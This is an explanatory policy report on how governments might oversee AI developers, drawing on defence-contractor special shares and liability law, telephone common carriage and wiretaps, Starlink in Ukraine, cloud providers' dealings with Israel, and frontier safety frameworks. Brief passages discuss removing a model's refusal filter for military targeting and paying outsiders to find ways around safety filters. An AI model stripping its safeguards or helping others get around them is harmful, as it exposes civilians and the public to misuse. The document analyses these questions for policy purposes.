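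The British government holds one special share in BAE Systems and another in Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for military aircraft and reactors for submarines. Without the government's consent, the companies cannot change certain parts of their constitutions, including a rule that no foreign investor may hold more than 15% of the voting shares. The special shares carry no ordinary votes and no claim on profits. BAE's chief executive must be British, and Rolls-Royce needs approval for some large sales of its assets.

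Neither special share lets ministers set prices or choose products, and investors have done well under both. The two companies' share prices rose several-fold between 2022 and 2025, although rearmament and a recovery in air travel explain much of that. A special share in an AI developer could block a foreign takeover or the transfer of a model's weights abroad. It would give the government no say over the release of a dangerous model unless its terms included that power, and ministers would then need experts who could judge the evidence within days.

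The United States took a more intrusive approach in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel and the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block plant closures and some other decisions. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill, but it reversed the plan after the commerce secretary objected. The share worked quickly, but it protected jobs at a politically sensitive plant rather than serving any clear military need.

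Ownership alone can give the state less influence. The government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile-engine business of the arms maker L3Harris, which made the Pentagon both an investor and a customer. Higher prices can benefit it as an investor and hurt it as a customer. If the government held both roles with an AI developer, officials might also hesitate to delay a profitable model.

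President Trump has also tried to influence what contractors do with their profits. In January 2026 he ordered the Pentagon to identify suppliers that were failing on their contracts while buying back shares or paying dividends. Those suppliers would have 15 days to propose improvements. Future contracts were to let the Pentagon forbid buybacks while a supplier was performing poorly, and to link executives' bonuses to results such as timely delivery.

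Defence shares fell when he announced the policy, then recovered after he called for a $1.5 trillion military budget. The order did not itself stop any payout, and its effect on later payouts is hard to isolate because rising demand also gave contractors reason to spend more on factories. Such an order would give the government almost no leverage over Anthropic, which plans no dividends and needs its cash for compute.

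### When the government specified the design

Following a government's instructions can also protect a supplier from lawsuits. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered the death of David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed off Virginia. His family argued that the maker had designed the escape hatch badly. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the court held that state law cannot make a military supplier pay for a design defect if three conditions are met:

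- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
- the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

Lower courts mostly widened this protection over the following decades, according to *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025). The Supreme Court limited it in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor at an American base in Afghanistan had badly hurt Winston Hencely, a soldier. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. Six of the nine justices let Hencely sue because the military had not ordered or authorised what Fluor did.

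The majority repeated an example from Boyle's case, in which the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity and the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Makers of standard commercial products generally get no protection either. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that trials like Hencely's would draw judges into military decisions. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress could give contractors wider immunity.

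Suppose a military customer asks a developer to remove a filter that makes its model refuse requests about targets. The developer warns in writing that the model sometimes confuses civilian and military buildings, and officials approve the exact change. The developer would have a good defence if someone later sued over the missing filter, but the defence would probably fail if the harm came from an error already in the commercial model, since no official had specified that error.

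A vaguer request, such as making the model refuse less often, would be riskier. The developer would choose the training data and could not predict every result, so a court might find the specification too imprecise. An "any lawful use" clause has the same weakness because it describes what the customer may do, not how the model should work. A developer that accepted the clause to avoid trouble with the Pentagon could still be sued over its own design choices. The third condition, however, would give developers a reason to test for dangers and report them before the military used the model.

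### Where the comparison fails

The US government buys about three quarters of what Lockheed Martin sells, so losing its approval would ruin the company. Anthropic earned so little from the Pentagon that the threat to cancel its contract put little pressure on the company, which helps explain why officials also tried to frighten its other customers. Palantir and the drone maker Anduril are closer to traditional contractors. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that their share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable companies.

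Arms makers also sell a product that changes slowly. Engineers can inspect a missile, approve its design and expect the next thousand to behave the same way. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and even its own researchers cannot fully predict how the new version will behave. Special shares and cost audits do not address this problem, so officials would need to test each version, with access to the developer's results and enough computing power to repeat the important experiments.

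Arms makers and AI developers differ most in who decides how their products are used. Missile makers have almost no civilian customers, and governments decide which foreign customers they may supply, so they have little need for a usage policy. AI developers sell to millions of people, some of whom will ask for help with fraud or weapons, so they must write rules and train their models to refuse some requests even before they sell to the military. The Pentagon can ask them to drop those rules for military use, but the tools it uses to control arms makers were not designed for deciding whether it should.

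## What telephone and satellite companies show

Telephone companies sell to nearly everyone, as AI developers hope to, and their customers include criminals, spies and armies. Governments decided long ago that a phone company may not choose among lawful callers, and later required it to help investigators listen to calls. SpaceX built its satellite internet service, Starlink, under far fewer such rules, and in 2022 Elon Musk could decide for himself where Ukraine's army used it.

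### The telephone bargain

A common carrier is a business that must serve all customers on equal terms. English courts placed a similar duty on innkeepers in the fourteenth century, and Congress applied it to railways in 1887 and later to telephones. The Communications Act of 1934 requires phone companies to provide service on reasonable request, at reasonable prices and without unreasonable discrimination.

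In return, American regulators mostly protected AT&T's Bell System from competition and let it earn a steady profit. They let a company charge enough to cover its running costs plus a percentage of the money it had invested. A company with $100 billion of approved equipment and an allowed return of 10% could earn $10 billion more than its costs. City and long-distance customers paid extra so that rural homes could afford a telephone, an aim known as universal service.

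Bell controlled more than 85% of local telephone service before its breakup in 1984, according to Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* Congress opened local markets to competition in 1996. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then went from supervising monopolies to refereeing between competitors as a result.

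| Part of the bargain | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal service | Still applies to telephone calls, but a court struck down the federal rule for internet access in January 2025 | Internet providers must treat all traffic equally, with exceptions such as network security |
| Regulated prices | Mostly gone, except for some small rural companies | Mostly limited to roaming, calls between member states and what dominant networks charge rivals |
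| Universal service | Carriers pay part of their interstate and international revenue into a federal fund | Households have a right to affordable calls and basic broadband, which governments may make the industry fund |
| Protected market | Gone | Gone in most member states since 1998 |

Phone companies have kept several of the duties and lost nearly all of the protection.

### If AI developers had to serve everyone

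In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose reviving part of the duty for AI. Their draft law would forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or access. A developer short of computing power could not favour its own investors, which at Anthropic include Amazon and Google.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up five days' notice before cutting its direct access to some models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partners, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Neither reason concerned safety, so banning such refusals would not have made anyone less safe.

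The draft lets developers block malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity. A developer whose model refused to help anyone design a virus would also comply, because it would be treating similar customers alike. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, would be a harder case. A security company that was denied access could argue that it was as trustworthy as one that received it, and a regulator would have to decide whether Anthropic had chosen for safety or commercial reasons. The draft would at least make developers publish their policies on denying service.

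A full telephone-style duty would go much further, because a phone company cannot refuse a lawful call on the grounds that it dislikes the purpose. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to allow every customer any lawful use, as Pete Hegseth demanded for the Pentagon. Many requests that worry safety researchers are legal, such as asking what makes a virus more contagious. A developer could refuse a dangerous use only after legislators had banned it.

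Lawrence, who wrote as policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, points out that telephone networks passively carry what customers say, while an AI model produces the content itself. A carrier that connects two criminals adds nothing to their plan, but a model might supply a missing step. This difference is a good reason not to give AI developers a carrier's duty to carry everything. It also makes it harder to justify giving them the protection carriers usually have from liability for what their customers say.

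The other half of the bargain, a protected market, might do more for safety. In the invented three-month delay, the developer lost customers because a rival launched in April. With a guaranteed return and no rival, it would lose little by waiting. But Bell used its monopoly to ban other companies' equipment from its lines. After the FCC overturned that ban in 1968, customers got answering machines and modems, and Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972.

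Guaranteed returns also reward spending, since more approved equipment means more profit, and Anthropic has already committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing. The usual justification for a protected monopoly, that a second network would be wasteful, is weak for AI. The market for access to models is concentrated, but customers can still switch providers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending in that market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

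### Wiretaps that the law requires

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American carriers to build networks that investigators can tap. When officials have legal authority, the carrier must be able to:

- intercept a particular customer's communications
- identify whom the customer is in contact with
- deliver both to the government
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting everyone else's privacy.

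The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires US telephone companies to build networks that can be wiretapped, but officials cannot dictate the design. The FCC extended this duty to broadband and many internet calling services in 2005. CALEA exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots.

In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone networks. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the group had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

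The hackers did not necessarily get in through the wiretap systems that CALEA requires. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official who said that at two companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to those systems. The systems were still an attractive target because a foreign spy service that can read wiretap requests may learn which of its agents the United States has found.

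The hackers used flaws that were already public and breached at least eight American companies, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Later reports put the number at nine. A study that CISA commissioned had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in 2022, but the agency withheld it for four years, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require better security. That is possible, but former officials told Gallagher that one weakness the study identified, an old signalling system called SS7, helped the hackers only with early reconnaissance.

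In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception, and proposed requiring them to write and follow security plans. Three industry associations objected, and in November the FCC's new majority withdrew both measures. The majority said that CALEA covered only part of the network and that cooperation worked better, since carriers had agreed to fix known flaws faster and tighten access. Commissioner Anna Gomez disagreed, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the attack had shown "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix such weaknesses.

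Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create security standards and independent certification, both voluntary, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. American law requires carriers to provide access for wiretaps but lets them decide much of the security around that access.

Copying that combination for AI would be a mistake. A built-in way for officials to read customers' conversations would attract the same spies, and investigators need it less. A phone call is lost unless somebody records it, but developers often store chats, which investigators can obtain with a warrant. Officials have a better case for special access when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. If that access includes the model's weights, security rules should bind both the officials and the developer.

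### The phone companies that helped, and the one that refused

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. In May 2006, USA Today reported that phone companies had also given the NSA records of tens of millions of Americans' calls.

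The public evidence is strongest against AT&T. A retired technician, Mark Klein, described a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. AT&T said it was obliged to help the agencies that protect the country, while Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over calling data, according to Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006). USA Today later wrote that it could not confirm that the latter two companies had contracts to supply the records.

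Qwest, which served much of the American West, refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, was troubled that the NSA claimed to need no court order. Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its proposal to the special court for intelligence surveillance, but the agency declined, according to press accounts quoted by EFF. The requests continued until Nacchio left in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in 2004, according to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*.

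Nacchio later alleged that the NSA and other agencies had punished Qwest by denying it contracts after he turned down an NSA request, ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports. He said he had refused on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks. His word is weak evidence, because he made the claim while fighting a conviction for insider trading. The trial judge had ruled the matter irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, so no court tested it. A company that loses secret contracts can seldom prove why, whereas Anthropic could show a judge the government's public statements.

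Qwest's position was easier to defend than Anthropic's, because Qwest thought the request broke the law and asked for a judge's approval, while Anthropic refused work that might have been legal. Even Emil Michael, who wants suppliers to follow the laws Congress passes, could hardly call Qwest's position undemocratic. But Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers, and the NSA kept collecting data from other companies.

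### Immunity for helping the state

Customers sued the companies they believed had helped the government. The appeal that settled the matter covered 33 cases (*Hepting v. AT&T Corp*, Ninth Circuit, 2011). Federal law sets minimum damages of $1,000 a person for some illegal disclosures of customers' records, so ten million successful claimants could have won at least $10 billion.

In 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss these cases if the US attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, certified one of five things. Three covered companies that had acted under a court order or one of two other kinds of formal legal authority. A fourth covered companies that had not helped at all. The fifth covered companies that had assisted a counter-terrorism programme that the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, if officials had told them in writing that the programme was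 lawful. A judge could reject the certificate only for lack of substantial evidence, had to examine classified material in private, and could not reveal which of the five applied.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified the cases, a trial judge dismissed them in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011. The Senate's intelligence committee had argued that lawsuits might make companies "unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". This argument has some merit, since a company cannot easily check the legal basis of a secret programme, but Qwest had found a way to check by asking for a court's approval.

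Congress left customers free to sue the government instead. Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) reports that the Ninth Circuit revived one such case on the day of the immunity ruling. The government argued that a trial would expose state secrets, and the customers lost in 2022 when the Supreme Court declined to hear their case. Senator Arlen Specter had proposed in 2008 that the government replace the companies as defendant, but the Senate rejected his plan, which would also have needed a way to deal with state secrets.

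The immunity for helping with the president's programme covered only past events, but it set an example that a developer's lawyers would know. A board that wanted to profile people for a defence agency could get written assurance that the work was legal and hope that Congress would protect the company if a court later disagreed. The example would also make it harder for a board to refuse on the grounds that helping could bankrupt the company. Legislators who want developers to question doubtful requests could limit immunity to companies that had asked for a court order or another independent review.

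### What happened with Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, at the Ukrainian government's request. Ukraine's army soon depended on it for drones and artillery.

SpaceX had never enabled service near Crimea when Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet there, and Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on. The best-known account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly described him ordering engineers to cut coverage, and Isaacson later corrected it.

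In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident, citing three people familiar with Musk's order. During a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to the Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones, artillery and a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, according to Brovko in *Reuters*. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to his fear of nuclear escalation. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong.

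If the Kherson account is right, that incident was more serious than the Crimean one, because troops who lose a service during an attack may die, while those who cannot get it in the first place can plan without it. Musk may have judged the nuclear risk correctly, but neither Ukraine's government nor its allies had authorized him to make that decision.

SpaceX and foreign donors paid for much of Ukraine's early Starlink service. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. That June the Pentagon said it had contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. A paying customer can demand guaranteed coverage, notice of changes and compensation more easily than someone using a donated service. But SpaceX still ran the network, so a contract could make a shutdown expensive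 but could not prevent one.

An AI model that runs in its developer's cloud resembles Starlink because the developer can restrict it during an operation. Developers lack that control over copies on the military's own computers. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down the Claude models the Pentagon had installed. Michael's fear of losing a model in the middle of a fight therefore applies more to OpenAI's cloud arrangement than to Anthropic's installed models, although an installed model may still refuse requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

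Ukraine had no comparable satellite network to turn to in 2022. The Pentagon has several AI suppliers, so it can keep a second model ready and write notice periods into its contracts.

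## What cloud providers show

Cloud companies resemble AI developers more closely than telephone or satellite companies do. They rent storage and computing power to governments and private customers, under usage policies that can forbid things the law allows. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in AI developers and sell those developers' models. In 2025 Microsoft enforced its policy against part of the Israeli military. Google and Amazon had reportedly promised the Israeli government that they would not enforce their policies in this way.

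### Recorded calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit intercepts communications, much as the NSA does for the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

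The documents suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, but they do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. They also show that Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Accounts of how the unit used the recordings come only from the interviews. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used them to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several people said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said that it had not known anyone was using its services to monitor civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli army said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

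In May 2025, after an earlier investigation, Microsoft reported finding no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms, but warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds (Microsoft, 2025). The calls it missed were on its own cloud, so a likelier reason for missing them is that Microsoft relied on company documents and interviews with staff and did not read the ministry's files.

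Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The firm also did not open the ministry's files, and worked from Microsoft's accounts, emails and internal documents. These showed that the ministry had used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report and is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" without breaking its privacy promises (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

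Smith referred only to "a unit", and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether he meant Unit 8200, according to The New Arab. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that he meant Unit 8200.

### Protests and dismissals

Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for about a year through the group No Azure for Apartheid. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two of them after they held an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024). It dismissed two more after a protester interrupted a speech in April 2025.

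That August, police arrested seven people who had occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired two employees who took part and two who had joined protest camps on its grounds, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). The company cited serious policy breaches and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

The protests probably helped prompt the first review, because Microsoft cited employees' concerns as a reason for it. But the company cut off services only after journalists published specific evidence, some of it from Microsoft's own documents. Sixty investors had also asked for better oversight in July 2025, but together they held $80 million of shares, about 0.002% of the company, so they had little power to force the decision.

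### What followed

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. In May 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes cited estimates that defence units had since moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google (*Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*). Neither article shows where the recordings went.

Globes also reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office was leaving after an internal investigation. According to the report, head office believed that the local managers had not been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. If head office was right, Microsoft had trouble supervising its own staff as well as its customer. The company declined to comment.

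In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the earlier findings. Microsoft said it would strengthen its reviews of national-security contracts before signing them, check how it manages staff with foreign security clearances, revisit contracts when circumstances change, and give employees more guidance. It had already created an anonymous channel for reporting misuse.

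The Decoder points out that nobody had examined the stored data and that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. EFF had complained in May that Microsoft had not said exactly which services it suspended. The defence ministry is still a customer. Its contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes expected the new one to be smaller.

Microsoft deserves credit for giving up some business to enforce its policy. It could switch off its own services but could not stop the unit from taking the recordings elsewhere, so an article in Lawfare overstates cloud companies' power when it describes them as holding a "kill switch" over state surveillance.

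### What Google and Amazon agreed to

In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to its ministries and armed forces. Journalists have since obtained several sets of documents about its terms.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) draws on an overview the Israeli government published. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes confidential Google reports. The Guardian and its Israeli partners later obtained leaked finance ministry papers, including a final version of the contract, according to The Wire, an Indian news site that republished their investigation.

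| Evidence | Who can check it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Israeli government's 63-page overview | Anyone | "Adjusted" terms replace the suppliers' usual ones, and the government may use any service in their catalogues |
| Google's internal reports, from before and after it won | Journalists who saw them | Google would have "very limited visibility" and little ability to leave a contract that Israel could extend to 23 years |
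| Leaked finance ministry papers | Journalists who saw them | Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use, even if it breaks their terms |
| Google's public statements | Anyone | Its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply, and the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work |

The adjusted terms are confidential. Google's statement could be literally true and still mean little, because one of its internal reports says any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour. The report also suggests the acceptable use policy was meant to stop things like computer viruses and illegal images, and it rates the risk of Israel breaking the policy as relatively low.

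Google knew about these limits before it bid. It estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

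The leaked papers also describe a secret way for Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court made them hand over Israeli data and forbade them to tell Israel. The company was to pay the Israeli government an amount that indicated the country involved. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, according to an extract from the Guardian's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

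Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry under its standard terms, so it could suspend services when it found a breach. If the leaked papers are accurate, Google and Amazon would have had no right under their contract with Israel to remove the same recordings if they had found them on their servers. A government that wants this protection can make suppliers compete to offer it, as Israel did.

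### Amazon and Parler

Amazon had shown a few months earlier how quickly it could drop a private customer. In January 2021, four days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, it suspended Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters that ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon said Parler had failed to control posts encouraging violence, and cited 98 examples it had reported over several weeks.

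Parler sued, arguing, among other things, that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service because the contract also let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a smaller host.

Parler's posts were public, so Amazon could read them without opening a customer's private files. Parler was also a small company that had accepted Amazon's standard contract. Three months later, Amazon won its share of Nimbus under terms that reportedly left it much less freedom. Usage policies therefore restrict small customers more than governments, although a government can do more damage with the same service.

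Many people who approved of Parler's removal would be uneasy about Amazon having the same power over a newspaper or a hospital. Notice periods and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, but in Parler's case they would have kept the violent posts online longer.

### Regulating the cloud as infrastructure

Regulators worry more about cloud services failing than about cloud companies choosing the wrong customers. In the United States, a cloud service that holds federal agencies' data normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs. The program began in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

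FedRAMP sorts services into low, moderate and high levels, according to how much harm a breach could do. Under the programme's traditional process, an independent assessor tests the provider's security controls, more than 400 of them at the high level, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must then keep reporting weaknesses. FedRAMP protects the government's data from intruders but does not assess whether an agency should be using the service to profile people.

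An AI developer can also sell to government through a cloud company that already has authorisation. In 2025, agencies could use Claude at the high authorisation level through both Amazon's and Google's clouds.

The European Union supervises cloud companies because so many banks and insurers depend on them. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in effect since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly instead of leaving this to each bank. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical, including Oracle, IBM, SAP and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

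Under DORA, one of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalty would be about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months.

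Those penalties do not apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation. The authorities can publicise its refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the service. That would be a severe threat, but supervisors would hesitate to carry it out if the banks had no alternative supplier.

Britain passed a similar law in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The Bank of England and two financial regulators can then investigate those suppliers, give them orders and restrict their services to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

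European supervisors could use their powers to check whether banks would cope if an AI model failed or its developer withdrew it, but they have no mandate to stop an intelligence agency from misusing the same model. Their concern for continuity could even make a cloud provider more reluctant to cut off a customer, at least in finance.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic. All three also rent computers to AI developers, sell other companies' models, and build competing models of their own: Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's MAI.

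In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, found that developers in these partnerships had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some cloud companies also gained rights to a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical and business information. Such terms would make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers.

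These ties can also protect a developer. In March 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence. If they had dropped Claude, Anthropic would have lost major sales channels and perhaps some of its computing capacity. All three were investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it, so they had good commercial reasons to keep offering Claude.

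The interests of a cloud provider and an AI developer whose model it hosts diverge when a government is also the provider's customer. Suppose a defence ministry pays a cloud provider $500 million a year, of which $50 million goes to a developer for its model. The developer objects to one use, and the ministry threatens to take the whole contract elsewhere. If it did, the developer would lose $50 million a year and the provider $450 million. The provider could more easily keep the ministry as a customer by offering another developer's model, or its own.

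### Can a host enforce a developer's limits?

A cloud provider can weaken a developer's limits without breaking any agreement. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure under its own terms. In October 2023, when OpenAI's policy still banned military use, Microsoft suggested to the Pentagon that OpenAI's image generator could help train battle-management software. OpenAI said it was not involved in the proposal. It dropped its blanket ban a few months later. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

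Other arrangements pass the developer's rules on to the customer. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells models from many developers, requires customers to accept each developer's terms. But Amazon runs the models in accounts it controls, and according to its documentation, developers cannot see customers' prompts there. Anthropic could therefore forbid mass surveillance in its terms but would still depend on Amazon to detect it.

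AI companies could find prohibited use harder to notice than Microsoft did. Microsoft was hosting a huge store of military audio files in the Netherlands, which was suspicious even to people who had not listened to them. Billing records for an AI model show how much text a customer processed, but a ministry translating manuals could process as much as one profiling a city's residents. Automated filters can check for forbidden requests, though a government may insist on turning them off or keeping the results secret.

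A developer could ask its host to investigate credible reports of misuse, let reviewers with security clearances examine the records, and suspend the model if the reviewers found a breach. Microsoft's experience suggests that such terms could work, especially if insiders and journalists can provide evidence. But they would conflict with a contract like Nimbus, in which the host has reportedly promised the government not to suspend anything. The developer would have to learn of that promise before handing over the model. Afterwards, it could withhold the next version from the host, but the government might be able to keep using the one it had.

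## Whether published safety commitments survive commercial pressure

A company can sign a contract that overrides its usage policy, as Google and Amazon reportedly did with Israel. A safety framework is easier to weaken, because the company wrote it alone and can usually change it without anyone's consent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all loosened published commitments since 2025, and all three cited competition. But in autumn 2026 Anthropic postponed training a model even though none of its published rules clearly required it to.

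### From a test to a safeguard

In the invented case of the delayed launch, the danger was that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework covers this danger, and the company starts by testing for it. In a small trial in 2025, it gave volunteers up to two days to plan how to obtain such a weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

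It then compares the results with a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic could not say for certain whether Opus 4 had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

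Those safeguards include automated filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users such as vaccine researchers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what the company may release. They then inform the board and the trustees. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the trustees must approve it.

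In the invented case, this policy would give the head of safety a strong argument for better filters but would not guarantee the three months, because the chief executive could conclude that the existing filters already met the standard.

### If a rival goes ahead without the safeguard

| Developer | Version | What the company will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Keep its current safeguards against biological misuse; delay its most capable models only in limited cases |
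| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its own safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may not adopt some measures unless other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | It counts a danger only if its model would "uniquely" enable it, so a rival's equally capable model could remove the need for a safeguard |
| xAI | August 2025 | It may release a risky model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, and could take a rival's release into account |

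Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that can greatly speed up AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

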